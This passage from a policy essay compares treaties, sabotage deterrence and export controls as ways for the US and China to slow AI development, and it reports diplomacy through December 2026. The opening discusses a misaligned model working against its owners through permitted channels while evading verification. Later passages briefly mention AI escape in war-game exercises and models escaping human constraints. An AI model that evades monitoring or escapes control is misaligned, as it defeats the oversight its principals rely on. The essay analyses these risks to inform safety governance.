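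The measure in the third row would show whether the model in use is the one that was tested, which confidential testing leaves open. Some rules are also infeasible for political reasons. The Oxford report predicts severe difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because states would be very reluctant to let inspectors examine them.

The last row differs from the others because the opponent is the AI itself. A reader of Cankaya's draft points out that its threat model includes only human opponents. A misaligned model could work against its owners through permitted channels, and its traffic would still match every hash because the record would be accurate. The threat of being caught might not deter such a model either, since it may not care about the penalties that restrain a government.

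## Treaties, threats and larger leads as ways to gain time

Inspectors can check a limit on AI only after two governments have agreed to it. A government that wants more time for safety work can try to negotiate such a limit. It can also threaten to sabotage a rival that comes close to superintelligence, or try to get far enough ahead to pause for a while without being overtaken.

| | What the rival has to do | Time it might gain | Likeliest failures |
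|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Accept limits and inspections | Ten years or more | One side leaves or cheats |
| Threat of sabotage | Believe the threat and hold back | Until a state can hide its project | The rival calls the bluff, or an attack starts a war |
| Larger lead | Fall behind and stay there | One to three years | The rival steals the technology, or the leader keeps racing |

The approaches overlap. Both of the treaties discussed here, for example, rely on threats to punish cheating.

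### The terms of the AI 2040 proposal

The AI 2040 proposal starts with chips. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones to data centres that both sides can monitor.

The two governments also agree on a ceiling for AI capability, which they raise at the same rate from the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and people all over the world can use them. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but 80,000 Hours notes that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by then.

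This is a slowdown only compared with an all-out race. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

The proposal assumes that China would sign either because its leaders had come to fear losing control of AI, or because they had concluded that they could not catch up and preferred an enforced tie to losing. Kokotajlo thinks they probably believe neither now, and that they would reject the deal unless that changed.

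### Why the proposal has a time limit

A permanent pause would avoid the dangers of superintelligence altogether, but the AI Futures Project doesn't expect any deal to last that long. *Introducing Plan A* bases this expectation mainly on the record of nuclear arms control.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| START, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons | 1994 to 2009 | It reached its expiry date |
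| New START, its successor | 2011 to 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later |
| The Iran nuclear deal | From January 2016 | The United States withdrew in May 2018 |

Better verification would probably not have saved New START or the Iran deal. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits when a new American president pulled out, and Russia's quarrel with the United States was about a war rather than missile counts. An AI agreement could also collapse for reasons unrelated to verification. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. Three nuclear agreements are too few to estimate the real rate.

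A more encouraging precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. They were trying out ways to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, partly because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two sides signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test monitoring equipment in each other's data centres before either government accepted a limit. But the nuclear treaty took sixteen years to come into force, which is longer than the whole AI 2040 scenario.

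The second reason for a time limit is that the hidden 1.5% of chips could produce an intelligence explosion after ten years or more, so the monitored projects should finish their work before then. Some people think a hidden project would be much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if it could reach superintelligence in two years with so little compute, the large projects could do so in a few months without a deal. This is a good argument that having no deal would be worse, but a two-year hidden project would still defeat the deal.

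Chips and algorithms also improve. If a university's computers could eventually handle training that now takes a data centre the size of a city, inspectors could not realistically find every dangerous project. *Introducing Plan A* adds that a long delay also postpones whatever help AI could give against pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers.

### What to do with the new chips if the deal collapses

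A deal that lets both countries keep building data centres makes its collapse more dangerous, because a renewed race would start with far more compute. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson works out how much faster that race could be. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

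| Year the deal collapses | Compute, compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

The AI 2040 proposal would deal with this through mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would need a regular coded message from the other country to keep working. Each country would also build its new data centres abroad, where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. The scenario puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side started an intelligence explosion, the other could destroy that side's compute, but would expect to lose its own in return.

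Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage it from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China would have to accept losing its own data centres to punish it. To prevent quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. China would end up weaker relative to its rival. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, and the United States would hold most of them, so China's compute would fall from about half that of the United States to about a tenth.

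The threat also has to work within days or hours. A government that spent a week checking the evidence might find that the intelligence explosion was already over. Davidson suggests that the countries could program very reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval, although this would make a false alarm catastrophic.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is deliberate, because nobody should destroy an economy over a tariff dispute. If other countries do not respond when the United States goes ahead, they must think the danger is fairly low, and they will have had years to study the evidence. This argument is reasonable if governments judge the danger well, but they would be weighing a certain and immediate economic loss against a risk that experts disagreed about. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve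 something dangerous.

Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Anyone resuming the race would then have to start by building chips, which takes years. Governments could also switch to building more compute later if improving software proved too risky, but they would find it very hard to demolish existing data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he suspects that new designs are more likely than larger models to break existing safety methods.

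### The MIRI draft and a halt of uncertain length

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue. A coalition led by the United States and China would regulate new training runs by size.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
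|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could hardly train new ones like them. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as many operations, respectively, as the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one.

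Limits on training soon lose their effect if algorithms keep improving. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match today's largest permitted model with a training run too small to need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone provided roughly two years' worth of improvement.

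The MIRI draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitored. MIRI thinks this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban would still be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since a few people can develop an idea without any visible equipment.

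The halt could last for decades. MIRI accepts that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger, but considers alignment too uncertain to plan on finishing it that quickly. Governments would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of successful results and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The coalition would first sanction countries that broke the rules, or that refused to join and built dangerous AI, and could then disrupt their projects by other means.

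MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about whether AIs near human level can safely do the alignment research. The AI 2040 proposal relies on such AIs to do it, which MIRI calls an irresponsible gamble because they might fail or might themselves be misaligned. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects people working with such AIs to settle on wrong answers. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as also seeing some chance that the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut development down.

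They also disagree about how long a treaty can last. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades, he would lean much more towards a full shutdown. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests making a shutdown less risky by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the treaty then collapsed, the commenter estimates, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier AI again. One of the proposal's authors replied that this might be at least as good as their own plan, but mainly worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

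### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

American opponents of a treaty expect China to cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China does not let agreements constrain it. Since China is behind in models and hardware, they expect it to gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They also reject the comparison with weapons, because missiles can be counted and capped, while AI is a general-purpose technology that strengthens a whole economy.

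The comparison is weak for AI in general, but both proposed treaties would count chips, which are physical objects. The point about who gains is harder to answer. Under the AI 2040 proposal, China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms. In the scenario, for instance, the deal gives the United States a lasting advantage in compute.

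China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, lists industries in which China already leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. It argues that China's leaders are unlikely to come to think that being several months behind in AI could ruin them. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

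In the same post, the critic objects that the proposal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job, American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries ban it. Governments would be reluctant to expose their economies to a rival on those terms. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. The author who replied invited suggestions for a better procedure and argued that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation. That may be true for the world as a whole, but each government would compare the deal with its own chances in a race.

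Critics also fear surveillance, because equipment that lets governments monitor AI use could let them read what citizens ask AI systems. MIRI acknowledges its own treaty creates some of the same danger but believes the alternative is worse. Superintelligence built under present conditions, it argues, might leave between one and ten people in control of it.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about one part of the plan and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, because an offer from a country that has already made sacrifices would be more convincing. He suggests requiring companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, which he guesses might slow progress by 25% to 50%. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

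His team has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. The players fairly often agreed on a drastic American and Chinese shutdown, usually after an AI had already escaped. Role-play is poor evidence about real governments, particularly when the people running it have strong views, but it illustrates how governments could become willing to sign a treaty too late for it to help.

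### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state can try to restrain a rival without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. A state facing that prospect would threaten to disable the rival's project, perhaps first with cyberattacks that corrupt its training and, as a last resort, with physical strikes on data centres. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

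In the best case, each state stops short of superintelligence because it expects sabotage if it continues, and no attack takes place. Neither state has to trust the other or let in inspectors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, keeping this standoff stable would require clear rules of escalation, some openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

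Deterrence requires a state to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and a new algorithm is invisible from outside. Barnett and Scher note that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let a rival state look in and interfere. A country that protected its models against the best foreign spies would therefore weaken its rival's ability to deter it.

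The two states also need to know which activities would provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher suggest that one such red line could be training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes red lines for AI development as unclear and impossible to monitor, and concludes that the arrangement is unlikely to be stable. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports this view, since a foreign intelligence agency would have much less evidence than the experts in that dispute had.

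Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival starts 20 large training runs in a year, and one of them is dangerous. If an agency recognises a dangerous run 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless one for it 10% of the time, it will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

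An attack might also start a war. Barnett and Scher point out that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation of the present rivalry between the United States and China. Each act of quieter sabotage carries less risk but causes a shorter delay, so a state would have to keep doing it. If each cyberattack delayed a project by two months and had a 5% chance of leading to war, two years of delay would take twelve attacks and carry a 46% chance of war.

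Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. A nuclear state can count on its submarines to survive a first strike, but a state whose AI project has failed may have no comparable way to strike back. *Against racing to AGI* observes that the threat of sabotage restrains only a government that already believes in it. A leader who never took the threat seriously might continue developing AI and treat the resulting sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

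Hendrycks has continued to defend the idea, including in Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue mainly that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI endangered their survival. If this is right, the practical choice is between a standoff with agreed signals and one without them, and measures such as a hotline are worthwhile even for people who dislike the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* notes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

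Even if states make threats as predicted, the threats may not stop anyone. Any deterrent effect would also be temporary, because dangerous projects would become smaller and easier to hide as chips and algorithms improved. The AI 2040 proposal has a time limit for the same reason. A treaty would at least give the two states inspectors and an agreed list of forbidden activities, whereas under deterrence each would have to guess what the other is doing and what it would forbid.

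### Trying to buy a larger lead

A lead of one to three years, as in Greenblatt's Plan B, would allow time for long tests and pauses without the rival's agreement. The present lead is far smaller. MIRI's 2025 draft estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Raschka's more recent comparison of models puts the gap at about three months.

The main tool for increasing the US lead is export controls, which deny Chinese developers the best chips and the machines to make them. The difference in spending between US and Chinese companies is already large. In testimony to a congressional committee, Chan said Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan said the United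 States would hold a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and reaching AGI first.

A national project could add to the lead by pooling the chips and researchers of competing American companies and giving them military protection against spies. It would also end the race between those companies. Hastings-Woodhouse would have such a project plan what to do if its model is stolen, a rival builds AGI or there are threats of military action.

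How long it takes to build a useful lead depends on how much the controls slow the rival. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead, and the rival then advances at a fixed fraction of the leader's normal speed, even while the leader pauses.

| Rival's speed, compared with the leader's | Time until the leader could pause for one year | Time until it could pause for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5 years | 15.5 years |
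| 75% | 2 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 1.5 years |

If the controls slow China only slightly, they will probably take too long to matter, because many forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. The leader also has to race while it builds its lead, so it begins its pause with a more dangerous model than it has today. A government that has spent two years telling the public it must beat China might find it hard to stop.

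Theft could cancel much of the lead that the United States gains from faster research. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies, in which case every American advance also speeds up China. Better security might therefore extend the lead more than faster research would.

Export controls may also speed up the rival's own chipmaking. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and practice, and gives the Chinese government a stronger reason to pay for new factories. This effect is hard to measure because China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the United States imposed broad controls in 2022. Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's, so the controls still seem to hold China back on balance, but that could change over a decade.

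The damage that chip export controls do to trust may be more immediate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. A Chinese leader who hears that belief from Washington has little reason to expect the United States to match China's restraint. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably also made cooperation less likely because smuggling has scattered chips across China that even its own government may be unable to find. If both countries later wanted a treaty, Beijing could not prove that those chips were idle, and Washington might assume that they belonged to a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

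A country that gains a lead also gives its rival more reason for sabotage. If the United States announced a national project to build superintelligence two years before anyone else, China might decide that it had to act before the project succeeded. Larger leads are therefore most useful for modest aims that need not make the rival fear permanent defeat, such as a few extra months of testing.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

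After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel could help under any of the three approaches. In a standoff over sabotage, for example, a government could use it to explain that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI, not its own military.

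Experts had disagreed about what the dialogue should attempt. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two sides to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, but it did not expect a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wanted agreements that put some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat an early conversation about risk as an arms control negotiation.

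Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments described the result differently. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

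Neither account mentions a limit on training, a capability ceiling or inspections. A promise of human control would also be hard to check, since a person who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically in control.

Some of the pressure to slow AI development comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could prepare these tools before agreeing on whether or when to use them. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, and in November he proposed a waiting period in American law. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to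 Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

Official Chinese writing also expresses more concern about AI than it used to. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit China's leaders to anything, but it is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view in July that they probably did not take loss of control very seriously.
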